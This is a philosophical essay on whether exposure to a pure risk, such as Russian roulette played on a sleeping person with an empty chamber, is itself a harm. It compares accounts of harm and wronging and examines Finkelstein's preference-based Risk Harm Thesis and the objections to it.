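# Whether being exposed to risk is itself a harm even if catastrophe never occurs

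## Pure risk, harm and wrong: the terms of the question

Philosophers who ask whether exposure to risk is itself a harm usually start with a case in which someone plays a single round of Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty, the player never does it again, and the sleeper never finds out.

Nearly everyone who writes about the case thinks the shooter acted badly, but they disagree about whether the shooter harmed the sleeper, wronged her without harming her, or did neither. Until recently, as Placani (2017) observes in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, moral philosophers mostly reasoned about acts with known outcomes, and few besides Robert Nozick discussed risk at length. Much of the current argument responds to a 2003 article, "Is Risk a Harm?", in which the legal theorist Claire Finkelstein argued that it is. Lawyers face the same question, because courts must decide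 whether someone exposed to a danger that never materialized has grounds to sue.

The danger to the sleeper is a pure risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed such cases under that name in "Imposing Risks", an essay in her 1986 collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk*. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives a strict definition: the risk does not lead to the harm it threatens, and the people it threatens neither know of it nor have any beliefs about it. The second condition comes from the legal philosopher John Oberdiek. In Rowe's example, a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who walks on without noticing the car. The risk would have been impure if she had hit him, or if he had seen her coming and been terrified, since the terror would itself be a harm.

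Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, call a risk pure whenever it fails to materialize, so a risk can be pure even if the victim knows about it. The strict definition also requires that the victim be unaware of the risk. It suits the present question better because it excludes fear, sleeplessness and the cost of new locks, leaving only the exposure.

A pure risk can exist without anyone imposing it. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* describes a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. If exposure to risk harms people, it presumably harms her too, although nobody imposed the risk on her.

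It also helps to distinguish outcome-harm from risk-harm. Outcome-harm is the injury, death or loss that occurs if a risk materializes, which in the roulette case would be the sleeper's death. Risk-harm is the harm, if any, of the exposure itself, whatever happens afterwards. Without this distinction, the idea that risk is a harm seems to fail by definition, because a risk of harm is a probability that harm will occur, and a probability of something is not the thing itself. Placani raises this worry and replies that risks are more than measurements, because people treat them as reasons to act, for example by staying out of dangerous streets. She concedes that this does not refute the worry. A better reply is that defenders of risk-harm think the sleeper suffered some harm other than a fraction of a death, which nobody in the debate thinks she suffered. They then have to say what that other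 harm is.

### Two accounts of harm

Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm depends on what harm is, and this literature relies mainly on two accounts. The first comes from the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg, who argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that an event harms a person when it sets back one of her legitimate interests. Some of these are ulterior interests, in the goals she happens to have, such as a career or a political cause. Others are welfare interests, in the things she needs to pursue almost any goal, such as physical health and freedom from coercion. Those who consider risk exposure a harm generally say that it sets back a welfare interest.

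The second is the counterfactual account. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) adopts a version in which an event harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. Being worse off means having lower wellbeing. Accounts of this type dominate the philosophy of harm, according to the abstract of Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), which sets out to challenge them.

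In an ordinary case of injury, a driver runs a red light and knocks over a cyclist, who breaks her wrist. On Feinberg's account, the collision harms her by setting back her interest in physical health and, if she is a violinist with an audition that week, an ulterior interest as well. On the counterfactual account, the harm is the difference in wellbeing between her actual life, with the pain and the missed audition, and the life she would have had if the driver had stopped. Both accounts correctly imply that the collision harmed her.

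The two accounts can lead to different conclusions when an injury has a lucky result. Suppose the broken wrist keeps the cyclist off a flight that crashes. Overall, she is far better off because of the collision, so on Bowen's version the driver did not harm her. If we consider her interests one at a time, we can still say that he set back her interest in an unbroken wrist, whatever else the collision led to.

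The two accounts are not straightforward rivals, though. Bowen separates the currency of harm (what a harmed person loses, such as wellbeing or satisfied desires) from its measure (what her condition is compared with). Feinberg's talk of interests mainly concerns the currency, and he also uses a counterfactual test to decide when an interest has been set back. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, weighs that test against a historical one, which compares the person with how she was before, and according to Placani he prefers the historical test. Most philosophers favour the counterfactual test. Unruh notes in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that they seldom take the historical one seriously because the counterexamples look fatal. For instance, a thief who steals a birthday cheque from the post leaves its recipient no poorer than she was the day before.

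The choice of baseline hardly matters for the sleeper. In health, comfort and everything she will ever notice, she is as well off as she was the previous evening and as she would have been had the shooter stayed in the kitchen. Anyone who says the shooter harmed her must therefore identify some other loss, either a drop in a component of wellbeing that can fall without her noticing or a setback to a legitimate interest from exposure alone. Stefánsson uses Feinberg's account on the ground that all parties to the debate have adopted it. Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Rowe have, but Bowen has not, and this difference in starting point may explain some of the disagreement between the two camps.

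### Harming and wronging

To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to her in particular, which gives her a complaint of her own. Rowe mentions two accounts of wronging. Feinberg held that one person wrongs another when his conduct violates her right without justification or excuse. Contractualists, who ground morality in what people can justify to one another, hold that he wrongs her when he fails to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. Either account is adequate for the roulette case.

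It is common to harm someone without wronging them. A woman who breaks an attacker's arm in justified self-defence harms him, since he is much worse off than he would have been, but he has no complaint against her. Cases of wronging without harming are more contrived. *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* (Bowen, 2022) describes a flight attendant who refuses to let a passenger board because he dislikes her. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The attendant left her far better off by accidentally saving her life, but he had no right to turn her away, and she could fairly resent it.

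Bowen thinks the sleeper is in the passenger's position. He suggests that if she found out, she would feel that the shooter had wronged *her*, not just acted wrongly. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, lists some signs that support this view. No amount of pleasure for the shooter or onlookers could justify the act. A third party could use force, even extreme force, to stop it. The state could legitimately punish it unless the shooter had a strong reason or excuse. Smith treats these as defeasible evidence that the act infringes a right. That seems correct, since someone could accept all of them but attribute them to how dangerous the shooter is. Still, they are good evidence that the shooter wronged the sleeper, and they do not depend on showing that she is worse off.

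### The Risk Harm Thesis and the possible answers

Rowe named the central claim the Risk Harm Thesis and gave it its usual wording: "an imposition of a risk of harm can itself constitute a harm." He rejects it. The word "can" makes the thesis quite modest, because a single genuine case of risk-harm would make it true. For that reason Bowen also asks whether exposure, if it matters morally, matters *because* it is harmful. If exposure harmed only people with unusual desires, for instance, the thesis would be true but would not explain what is wrong with playing roulette on everybody else.

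Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, examines the Harm View, which holds that imposing a pure risk is wrong when and because the risk is harmful. (The wrong is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations may outweigh it.) She distinguishes two claims within this view. On the Constitutive Claim, being at risk is itself a way of being worse off, just as being in pain is. On the Contingent Claim, the risk is harmful because of what it goes on to cause, such as distress. She rejects the Constitutive Claim and accepts the Contingent Claim for a narrow range of cases. But the Contingent Claim identifies no harm to a sleeper who never learns of the risk. It can apply to pure risks only because Maheshwari, like Parr and Slavny, counts every risk that fails to materialize as pure. On the strict definition, a risk that frightens its target is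 no longer pure.

The main positions on the sleeper are these:

- Exposure harms her. Finkelstein and Oberdiek defend this for pure risks, and Stefánsson argues that Rowe's objections do not rule it out. Placani defends it for risks that someone imposes intentionally on people who have not consented.
- Exposure wrongs her without harming her. Bowen holds this view. Perry, as Placani reports him, allows that a risk might be a wrong but denies that it can be a harm.
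- Exposure harms people only through its effects, such as fear or costly precautions, so it did not harm her. This is Maheshwari's position, and she can add that the shooter wronged the sleeper on other grounds.
- Only materialized harm counts. Placani places the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd at this end of the debate, on the ground that calling a risk of harm a harm, or a risk of wrong a wrong, leads to a vicious circle.

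These categories overlap. Placani thinks that some risks both harm and wrong people, and that the harm depends on the wrong. It is also unclear which view is orthodox. Bowen calls the harm view a popular explanation of what is wrong with roulette, while Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, says the dominant view is that risk is not itself a harm, and defends a "widely unpopular" alternative based on people's desires.

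### What depends on the answer

Moral and legal theory already relies heavily on the concept of harm, and Bowen points out that much of it would extend to risk without extra work if exposure were a harm. Bowen claims only that this would make theorising easier. That convenience is not evidence that exposure *is* a harm, and it may even be a reason for suspicion, since people are tempted to accept a convenient conclusion on weak evidence.

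The harm principle limits what the state may forbid, and Bowen distinguishes two readings of it. On one, which some find in John Stuart Mill, the state may restrict a person's liberty only if what it restricts would have harmed others. On the other, Feinberg's, preventing harm to others is always a good reason in favour of a criminal law. In a passage reproduced in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Mill gives society jurisdiction over conduct that "affects prejudicially the interest of others". If exposure to risk is a harm, a round of Russian roulette on an empty chamber plainly does this. If it is not, Feinberg's version still provides a fairly good case for banning roulette, because a ban prevents the deaths in the rounds where the gun fires. On the strict reading of Mill, it is harder to justify forbidding a round in which the gun does not fire.

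The strength of rights is harder to explain. Many theories tie the strength of a right to how badly its holder would fare if someone violated it, which explains why a right against torture is so much stronger than a right against a slap. But the sleeper fares no worse, so these theories, taken at face value, imply that her right against the shooter has no strength, when it ought to be among the strongest she has. The problem is most serious for the interest theory of rights, which holds that a person has a right only if her wellbeing is important enough to place someone else under a duty. Bowen keeps the account of harm but revises the account of rights, so that rights protect people in nearby possible situations as well as in the actual one.

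The answer also affects who owes compensation. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and they quote Finkelstein's line that "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". Rowe points out that if the Risk Harm Thesis is true, far more conduct calls for compensation than anyone now supposes, including that of every drunk driver who got home without hitting anybody. If it is false, the harm requirement may need to be reconsidered, because people may have accepted it partly in the belief that risks are harms. David McCarthy had already argued in 1996 that we can owe compensation for a risk that did no harm. By contrast, Adler (2003) concludes in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk, understood as a statistical frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime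 if liability in those areas requires harm. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) reaches a similar result for negligence, on the grounds that the duties involved are to avoid injuring people, not to avoid endangering them.

A rescuer might also walk in while the shooter is taking aim. Most theories of defensive force permit it only in proportion to the harm it averts. The chamber is empty, so if exposure is not a harm, force against the shooter averts none and looks disproportionate. The rescuer may well be justified anyway, because she cannot see into the cylinder and has to act on the danger as it appears to her. But that leaves the shooter's position unclear. Unless the shooter's conduct makes her liable to defensive force, she keeps her ordinary right not to be attacked. People may usually defend themselves when someone violates that right, so a shooter who kept it would be entitled to fight off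 the rescuer.

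## The sleeping victim and the gun that does not fire

Bowen calls the case Roulette, the sleeper Target and the housemate who pulls the trigger Shooter. Each detail rules out another way Target could have been harmed. She is not injured because the chamber is empty, she feels no terror because she is asleep, and she faces no further danger because Shooter gives up the game. If that night still left her worse off, the exposure to risk must be the reason.

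The case isolates harm well, but it is a less clean test of wrongs. Shooter walks into a bedroom at night and points a gun at someone who trusted her enough to share a home. Target could object to the intrusion and the breach of trust even if Shooter had checked that the gun was empty, so some of our horror may have nothing to do with risk. Both disappear if Shooter instead stands in the garden and aims through an open window at a stranger, but hardly anyone would think much better of her.

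Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, points out that our judgement of such a shooter does not seem to depend on the outcome. She quotes Parr and Slavny's claim that people who impose risks commit wrongs "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn up snake eyes". The case alone can establish little more than that Shooter had acted wrongly by the time she pulled the trigger, whatever was in the chamber. It doesn't follow that she harmed Target, because we would judge her the same way if she had wronged Target without causing harm, or if we were simply appalled by someone who gambles with a life for fun.

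### Signs that Shooter infringed a right

Smith's three signs (others may use force to stop the act, the state may punish it, and no amount of pleasure justifies it) come from a common view of what rights do. Many theorists think that rights license defence and punishment when someone threatens or infringes them. Many also think that rights rule out certain justifications, including appeals to what people would enjoy. Enough enjoyment might excuse the noise of a street party, but it could not excuse Shooter, even if a million people enjoyed watching.

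This is evidence about rights, but it leaves open whether exposure to risk is itself a harm. Smith stipulates that the victim suffers no actual harm, and he lets readers take "harm" to mean only physical injury and death. He knows that some philosophers count the exposure as a harm in a broader sense. On that view, the right against risk might be part of the ordinary right not to be harmed. As far as he can tell, he would then have to reword his puzzles about risk, but this would not immediately solve them.

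The signs might also reflect Shooter's bad character more than anything she did to Target. Two of Smith's cases bear on this, although he designed them to answer a different proposal, that the shooter's intentions explain why roulette is worse than everyday risk-taking. In one, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays roulette on his neighbour with a revolver picked at random from a large set, only one of which holds a bullet. He just wants toast and has no wish to endanger anyone. Smith thinks others could still use force to stop him and the state could still punish him. In the other case, a man switches on his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to the minute risk of a fatal fire. His motive is nasty, but if the neighbour broke his fingers, or even just smashed the toaster, our sympathies would shift to the toaster's owner.

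So the signs follow the act more closely than the intention behind it. They aren't entirely separate from culpability, though, because the man who plays roulette to get toast is still reckless with someone's life.

A blameless shooter would be a better control. Suppose an actor is rehearsing a scene beside a sleeping colleague, and the props master has given her good reason to believe that her revolver is a replica, when it is in fact real and has one live round in its six chambers. She aims at her colleague and pulls the trigger, and the gun does not fire. A bystander who knew the truth would certainly have been permitted to wrench the gun from her hand, and perhaps to use more force than that. Yet it would be absurd to punish her. Smith allows for this by making an exception for excuses, but the case shows that one of his signs of a wrong, permission to use force, depends mostly on the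 danger to the victim, while another, permission to punish, also depends on blame. Permission to use force is also fairly weak evidence of a wrong on its own, since we may use force against a falling branch, which cannot wrong anyone.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose Shooter aims at Target but never pulls the trigger. The risk to Target and Shooter's culpability both depend on why. If Shooter never meant to fire, the danger was that the gun would go off by accident, and Target's complaint is mainly that someone pointed a loaded gun at her. Suppose instead that Shooter resolved to pull the trigger if a coin landed heads, and it landed tails. Target then faced a one-in-twelve chance of death, half the chance in Roulette. Anyone who thinks that exposure to risk harms people, and harms them more as the probability rises, should say that the coin toss harmed Target about half as much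 as a round of Roulette would have. Shooter is about as culpable as in Roulette, since only the coin stopped her. If she lost her nerve without any coin, she deserves a little credit for stopping, and the size of the risk is hard to state because it depended on how likely she was to go through with it. Pulling the trigger commits Shooter to the gamble, which affects how much we blame her, but Target can be in danger before then.

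Bowen also considers victims who are infants, people with severe mental disabilities, or people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. He thinks that playing roulette on any of them is clearly a serious moral matter, and few would disagree. The act is at least as wrong as it is with a competent adult, and the person who does it is at least as culpable. Bowen finds it implausible that exposure to the risk should harm a competent adult but not a baby. A defender of risk-harm could reply that some harms require particular capacities. A baby can't suffer damage to a professional reputation, for instance. But then something other than the harm of exposure must make it wrong to play roulette on the baby, and it may well be enough to explain the adult case too.

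If the victim is a dog, the questions of harm, wronging and culpability may have different answers. Bowen notes that a kick harms his dog just as it harms him, so someone who thinks that exposure to risk harms people needs a reason to deny that it harms dogs. It is more contentious whether Shooter *wrongs* the dog, because that depends on whether we owe duties to animals themselves. She is plainly culpable either way. People can condemn her without having decided whether she harms or wrongs the dog, and perhaps some people who condemn her in Roulette haven't settled those questions either.

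Stefánsson's woman with the undetected heart condition is the clearest test of whether risk itself is a harm, because nobody endangered her or failed in a duty to her. Any objection to her condition must therefore be that it harms her. Harm doesn't require an agent, since a tree that blows over in the wind can harm the person it lands on. Stefánsson thinks the risk itself might interfere with the woman's interest in safety, whether or not she knows about it.

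The intuition is much weaker here than in Roulette. If she had known about the condition, she would have paid a good deal to have a surgeon correct it, but she would have been paying for a lower chance of dying, and that doesn't show that the years of risk were bad for her in themselves. If she learned at ninety that her heart could have killed her at any time, she might shudder, but I doubt many people in her position would conclude that their lives had gone worse than they thought. A defender of risk-harm can say that the harm is just as real and that we overlook it because there is nobody to be angry with. That may be so, but then our anger at Shooter is poor evidence that Target was harmed.

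Finally, suppose Shooter confesses over breakfast. Target may now be distressed and afraid that it will happen again, whatever Shooter promises. Bowen imagines her buying a lock, spending time at friends' houses or moving out. These are real harms, but they come from what Target has learned, and she would have escaped them if Shooter had kept quiet. It would be strange to conclude that Shooter should therefore have kept quiet, as though she did nothing to Target until she confessed. Bowen expects Target to feel wronged, and that feeling would be about the night itself, which suggests that Shooter had wronged her before confessing. Target's distress is weaker evidence that Shooter had also already harmed her, because the wrong and the fear of a repetition could explain all of it. The woman with the heart condition, who has neither reason for distress, would probably feel relieved if a doctor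 told her that it had cleared up years ago.

The risk itself is fairly uncontroversial in all these variants. Rowe's examples of a gun that secretly holds a blank and a lottery-ball machine wired to a trigger raise the separate question of whose probability makes something a risk.

### Harms the victim never notices

A quick argument that Target suffered no harm is that she never felt anything. Nagel (1970) considered the general version of this argument in *Death*, while asking whether it is bad for us to die. *Death does not harm the one who dies* explains that death can harm us by depriving us of further life only if something can harm us without being unpleasant. Nagel's main counterexample was a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back while being polite to his face. This looks like a misfortune for him even if he never suffers from it. Nagel added that we are unhappy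 to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, which is more natural than saying that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes us unhappy.

Hedonists, who think that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, can reject this and say that the man is fine until he finds out. Bowen notes that a hedonist must also deny that pure risk is itself harmful. But most people find the betrayal example convincing, and for them the fact that Target is asleep can't settle whether the risk harmed her. If Shooter had killed her painlessly, she would never have known about that either, yet it would have been about the worst harm she could suffer.

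The comparison supports the view that risk is itself a harm less than it first seems to. The man's friends betrayed him, so he lacked the loyalty he wanted and thought he had. The shooting that threatened Target never took place, and her interest in staying alive was not set back. A closer parallel would be a friend who rings a journalist to pass on the man's secret, finds the line engaged and never tries again. If this friend seems to have harmed him, that may be because he has a worse friend than he believed. Bowen doubts that other people's attitudes towards us affect our wellbeing in themselves, except perhaps where we have a valuable relationship with them. That exception might cover a housemate who is also a friend, but not a stranger in the garden.

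A defender can fairly answer that something did happen to Target, namely the exposure, so the betrayal example doesn't refute risk-harm either. But we already have a good idea of why betrayal is bad for the person betrayed, even if he never finds out. The defender still needs to explain why an exposure that leads to nothing is bad for Target.

Unnoticed wrongs are easier to find than unnoticed harms. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that the harm principle, read narrowly, misses a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. In his example, a stranger lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings his own bedding and leaves no trace, so you never find out. You are no worse off, but he had no right to be there. Ripstein argues that this is wrong because each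 person has a sphere in which she is sovereign, and he would replace the harm principle with one that protects that sphere.

The common law reached a similar view of land. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reproduces *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case from North Carolina. The defendant had gone onto the plaintiff's unenclosed land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass, but the appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the extent of the injury affects only the damages.

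Smith's signs are present in a mild form in the napper's case. You could use some force to get him out, the state could fine him, and sleeping wonderfully doesn't justify his nap. Since he did no harm, the signs can't be evidence that Target was harmed. But the napper used something of yours, whereas Shooter, once we move her into the garden, has touched nothing of Target's. A theory of trespass therefore doesn't automatically explain what is wrong with Roulette.

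### Verdicts that any account must explain

Some verdicts are firm enough that an account of pure risk should explain them or give a good reason for rejecting them.

- **Shooter wrongs Target, and the empty chamber doesn't undo it.** The complaint belongs to Target, even if she never gets to make it, and she would have it as an infant too. An account that rests on her plans, choices or wishes will need something extra for the infant.
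- **The wrong gets worse as the threatened harm gets worse.** Playing roulette with a paintball gun is a much smaller wrong. Maheshwari takes this pattern to favour what she calls Unificationism, which explains the wrong of risking a killing by the wrong of killing. She accepts that someone who thinks exposure is harmful can explain the pattern as well.
- **Long odds don't make roulette innocent.** With one bullet among a hundred thousand six-chambered revolvers, the chance of death is one in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it falls below the risk from making toast, which Smith puts at one in billions or less. Roulette still looks wrong and toast doesn't. Smith's explanation is that a death would be a normal result of roulette at any odds, whereas a fatal toaster fire would take something like faulty wiring or a gas leak.
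- **Natural risks wrong nobody.** Someone who thinks that exposure harms Target but not the woman with the heart condition has to explain what Shooter's involvement adds. The obvious candidate is disrespect, which may be better suited to explaining a wrong than a harm.

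## Risk as the frustration of a preference for safety

The simplest reason to think that exposure to risk harms the sleeper is that she would not have wanted it. Finkelstein (2003) developed this idea into a theory in *Is Risk a Harm?*. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, also credits Finkelstein with the name "Risk Harm Thesis", so the label is older than Rowe's article.

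As Maheshwari, Bowen and Herington present it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's welfare at a given time depends on how well the world matches her preferences.
2. People prefer a lower chance of injury or death to a higher one, and have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they do not want.
3. Anyone who raises that chance therefore leaves them with less welfare than they would otherwise have had, and sets back the interest.
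4. This loss occurs at the time of the exposure, so it does not vanish if no injury follows.

In Finkelstein's example, Bill neglects to repair his plane's engine and takes passengers up anyway. Suppose the plane lands on time and no passenger ever learns about the engine. During the flight, each passenger belongs to the group of people who fly in defective planes, which has a higher death rate than the group who fly in sound ones. Each would have preferred to be in the safer group. Finkelstein concludes that Bill harmed them all, and that the harm "does not evaporate the moment it is clear no outcome harm will result."

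The harm could outlast the danger. If a passenger has a headache for an hour and it clears up before landing, her day still included an hour of pain. An hour with an unmet preference for safety could count against her day in the same way. But as Maheshwari points out, this argument works only if the passengers lost something while they were in the air.

Ordinary behaviour suggests that people do prefer safety. They wear seat belts and strengthen their houses against earthquakes, and Herington observes that few regret paying for insurance they never needed. But this behaviour, like the willingness of the woman with the heart condition to pay for surgery, doesn't show that danger is bad for people when the feared event never happens. A homeowner whose house never burned down needn't think that her uninsured neighbour, whose house didn't burn down either, was worse off.

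The argument also depends heavily on its first premise. Feinberg denied that a mere desire, however strong, gives someone an interest in his sense, so Finkelstein can't show that an unwanted risk sets back a person's interests just by borrowing his account of harm. She needs a theory on which getting what we want is at least part of what makes our lives go well. Many philosophers accept such theories, but they disagree about which desires count.

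### Actual and informed preferences

Bowen finds a dilemma in Adler, Perry and Oberdiek. One option is that a person's actual preferences determine what is good for her. Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, including danger, and that on this view a risk someone likes would not harm her. Oberdiek objects more generally that we often want things that are bad for us because we don't know enough about them. In Bowen's example, someone wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. It seems odd to say that her life goes better if she gets the pie.

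An obvious repair is to count only the preferences she would have if she knew all the facts, but this seems to leave no risk for her to object to. A passenger who knew all the facts would know whether the plane was going to crash. If it was, she would object to the crash, and if it wasn't, she would have no reason to mind the engine.

Bowen thinks that a defender of Finkelstein can answer both objections. The defender can accept Perry's point that the account finds no harm to someone who doesn't mind a risk, because this follows from the view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, and many people hold desire theories for that reason. Eating the pie could be good for the eater in one respect but bad overall, because it satisfies one desire and frustrates many others. Bowen adds that suffering the same reaction would be worse if she hadn't wanted the pie. But he doubts that this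 answer covers every case. If someone chooses an option only because she wrongly believes that it will hurt less than the alternative, it is hard to see which of her desires it satisfies, even in part.

His answer to the worry about full information is to separate what someone could know before an event from what she could know only afterwards. Suppose that the allergy causes a reaction half the time. Before eating, a well-informed person would know about the allergy and the odds, but not whether this particular slice would make her ill. She would probably leave it on the plate. Similarly, a well-informed passenger would know that the engine was faulty and how often such engines fail, but not that this one would hold. She would have made no mistake about her situation, and she would still have a risk to object to. (If the laws of nature settle everything in advance, complete knowledge of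 the facts before take-off would reveal the landing as well. Bowen therefore suggests asking what a *reasonably* informed person would prefer, and Oberdiek had already allowed that an account along those lines might be possible.)

An informed preference about risk is therefore coherent, but it is less clear that we can use it to judge how well someone's life went. Suppose she eats the slice, enjoys it and has no reaction. If we judge by what she would have wanted had she known the odds, the pie was bad for her. Most people would say that eating it was foolish but did her no harm. We asked about her informed preferences to correct her mistakes about what is good for her, and the fact that this slice caused no reaction seems as relevant to that as her allergy. A defender could reply that preferences exist to guide choices, and that we have to choose before we know the outcome. That is a good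 reason to consider the odds when deciding whether to board a plane, but the question here is whether the flight harmed passengers who landed safely.

Herington makes a similar point with a case in which nobody imposes the risk. Carol has a healthy heart. Bao has a congenital defect with a 30% chance of killing her each year, but a laboratory mix-up leads her to believe she is healthy. Ava has the same defect and knows it. From thirty to forty they live outwardly identical lives, and then all three die in a car accident. Bao's chance of surviving those ten years was under 3%. Herington grants that many of us would choose Carol's life over Bao's even if we knew that the two lives would feel exactly the same. But an adviser who knew that Bao's heart would not fail would have little reason to wish that she did not have the defect, and he concludes that only Ava is worse off than Carol.

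That intuition about choosing Carol's life is probably the best evidence for Finkelstein's view, because people still have it when told to assume that nothing will go wrong. But it is weaker evidence if they don't fully accept that assumption. Someone who imagines living with a risk of "30% a year" may find it hard to ignore the danger completely when she chooses.

Herington also doubts that a wish can affect someone's welfare if she never learns whether it came true. In his example, a subway passenger hopes that an attractive stranger finds them attractive. The stranger does, but neither shows any interest, and they get off at different stops. Herington thinks the passenger gained nothing from the wish coming true. Some desire theorists avoid the problem by holding that we benefit only when we want something and also *believe* that we have it. On that view, Bao loses nothing, because she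 wanted a sound heart and believed she had one. The sleeper loses nothing either. Herington admits that not everyone will find cases like the subway one decisive. Anyone who thinks that secret betrayal is bad for the man whose friends mock him already accepts that a wish can affect someone's welfare even if he never learns whether it came true.

### Why people want to be safe

After defending Finkelstein against the dilemma, Bowen raises an objection that he considers much harder to avoid. People mostly want safety because they don't want to get hurt. Bowen calls such a desire derivative, because we want its object for the sake of something else. He argues that only non-derivative desires, whose objects we want for their own sake, bear directly on welfare.

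Bowen borrows an example from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes. Intuitively, the snow did him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Bowen adds a case about apples. In one world you can reach the last apple on the tree by hand, and in another you need a ladder, which is nearby. If satisfying derivative desires made you better off, you would be better off needing the ladder, since you would satisfy a desire for the ladder as well as one for the apple. The same double counting would affect Bill's passengers. They want to live, so they want a safe flight, so they want a sound engine, so they want a conscientious mechanic. It would be absurd if Bill harmed them more the further they had followed this chain.

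Dan isn't quite in the passengers' position, however. He got the snow but missed the skiing, whereas they missed out on safety but still got what they wanted it for. A closer comparison would be a case where it doesn't snow, but the resort covers the slopes with perfect artificial snow overnight and Dan has a wonderful day. Unless he also likes snowfall for its own sake, he seems no worse off for not getting the snowfall he wanted. So Bowen's argument still works, and it may even be stronger, because in this version Dan clearly lost nothing he cared about.

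A defender might say that safety is more closely connected to survival than snow is to skiing. Snow is a means to skiing, and other means might do. A low chance of death is about as much of survival as anyone can have before the outcome is settled, rather than a replaceable means to it. Perhaps, then, exposure to risk frustrates the passengers' wish not to be injured, which is not derivative in the way a wish for safety is.

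Maheshwari raises two problems with this proposal. Desire theorists commonly measure the harm of an unmet desire by multiplying its strength by how long it goes unmet. If the desire not to be injured has a fixed strength, an hour at a 1% risk of injury is then as harmful as an hour at a 50% risk, although the 50% risk is surely worse. The measure also makes an hour at a 50% risk in which nothing happens sixty times as harmful as a minute at a 50% risk that ends in injury.

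The sixty-fold difference is less of a problem than it looks, since it covers only the harm of the exposure, and the injury would be a separate, large harm. Finkelstein thinks that outcome-harm absorbs risk-harm when a risk materializes, so on her view we shouldn't simply add the two. The equal scores for 1% and 50% are harder to explain away. A defender who says that a 1% risk frustrates the wish only slightly seems to misdescribe the wish, because a passenger who wanted to arrive uninjured, and did, got everything she wanted, whatever the odds had been.

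Bowen also tries to separate a wish for safety from any wish to avoid injury. He imagines a woman, Bloggs, whose compensation for some harm would make her rationally indifferent between suffering and escaping it. The compensation covers any anxiety and accounts for her aversion to risk. Bowen would find it very odd if Bloggs still objected to being at risk of that harm. This suggests that our ordinary wishes for safety depend on our wish not to be hurt.

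This seems right for something like a suitcase. If an airline would pay its owner enough to leave her fully indifferent to losing it, it would be odd for her to lie awake over the chance of losing it. If the baggage handlers' carelessness annoyed her, her complaint would be about the handlers. The test is harder to apply to the risk of death in the roulette case, because no payment to a dead person makes up for her death. Still, people have a far stronger ordinary reason to avoid death than to avoid small harms, so it would be surprising if they wanted safety from small harms only as a means but safety from death for its own sake.

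Bowen leaves open that someone could want safety for its own sake, and on a desire theory exposure to risk would harm her. But then a round of Russian roulette would harm a person who values safety for its own sake but not one who merely wants to stay alive. He finds this very counterintuitive, and a harm that only the first person suffers can't explain why roulette matters morally.

### Infants, future people and everyday risks

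Most of Maheshwari's counterexamples involve people who don't have a preference for safety. A newborn baby on Bill's plane has no view about defective engines. People who don't yet exist have no actual preferences about the climate risks we are creating for them. One passenger loves flying in dangerous planes for the adrenaline, and another wrongly believes that facing death will bring her good luck. Maheshwari thinks that whoever imposes the risk acts wrongly in each case, and that the frustration of an actual preference can't explain why.

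Babies are the most serious problem for the view that risk harms people by frustrating their preference for safety. Bowen takes actual desires to be those someone would report if asked, which includes a sleeping adult's strong desire for safety but leaves out newborns, who would report nothing. Maheshwari says that we know nothing about the preferences of future people. This seems too strong, since we can be fairly confident that people born in 2150 will not want to drown. The difficulty is more one of timing, because on the standard version of the theory she discusses, a person has to want something at the same time as the world fails to provide it, and people who don't exist yet want nothing now. A defender could say that the harm begins once they are alive, want to be safe and are still at risk. That would cover long-lasting dangers, but not those that pass before they are born.

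The two eccentric passengers are less troubling than they first appear, because their preferences for danger are derivative. The thrill-seeker wants danger for the rush, which she doesn't get from an engine fault she doesn't know about, and the superstitious passenger wants it for the luck. A theory that ignores derivative desires therefore implies that neither passenger gains anything from the faulty engine. But the other passengers' dislike of the faulty engine is usually derivative too, so the theory ignores that as well.

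Maheshwari also argues that, on Finkelstein's view, we would be harming each other constantly, because nearly everything we do carries some risk to someone. If people want to be free of risk, driving to the shops would harm everyone on the route. She thinks this stretches the idea of harm beyond its ordinary limits and makes the duty not to harm others look trivial.

The objection is strongest if the preference is to be free of risk altogether. But that preference would be useless to Finkelstein, because the passengers couldn't have satisfied it even before they boarded, and Bill's engine would have made no difference to it. She needs a preference for less risk over more, which is how Herington describes it. Driving to the shops then frustrates the preference very slightly, and it doesn't seem absurd that we do each other very slight harms all the time. A neighbour's cooking smells can be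 unpleasant for a moment, and we can admit this without taking the duty not to break people's legs any less seriously. We can count these as harms without treating each one as a serious wrong, which would be absurd.

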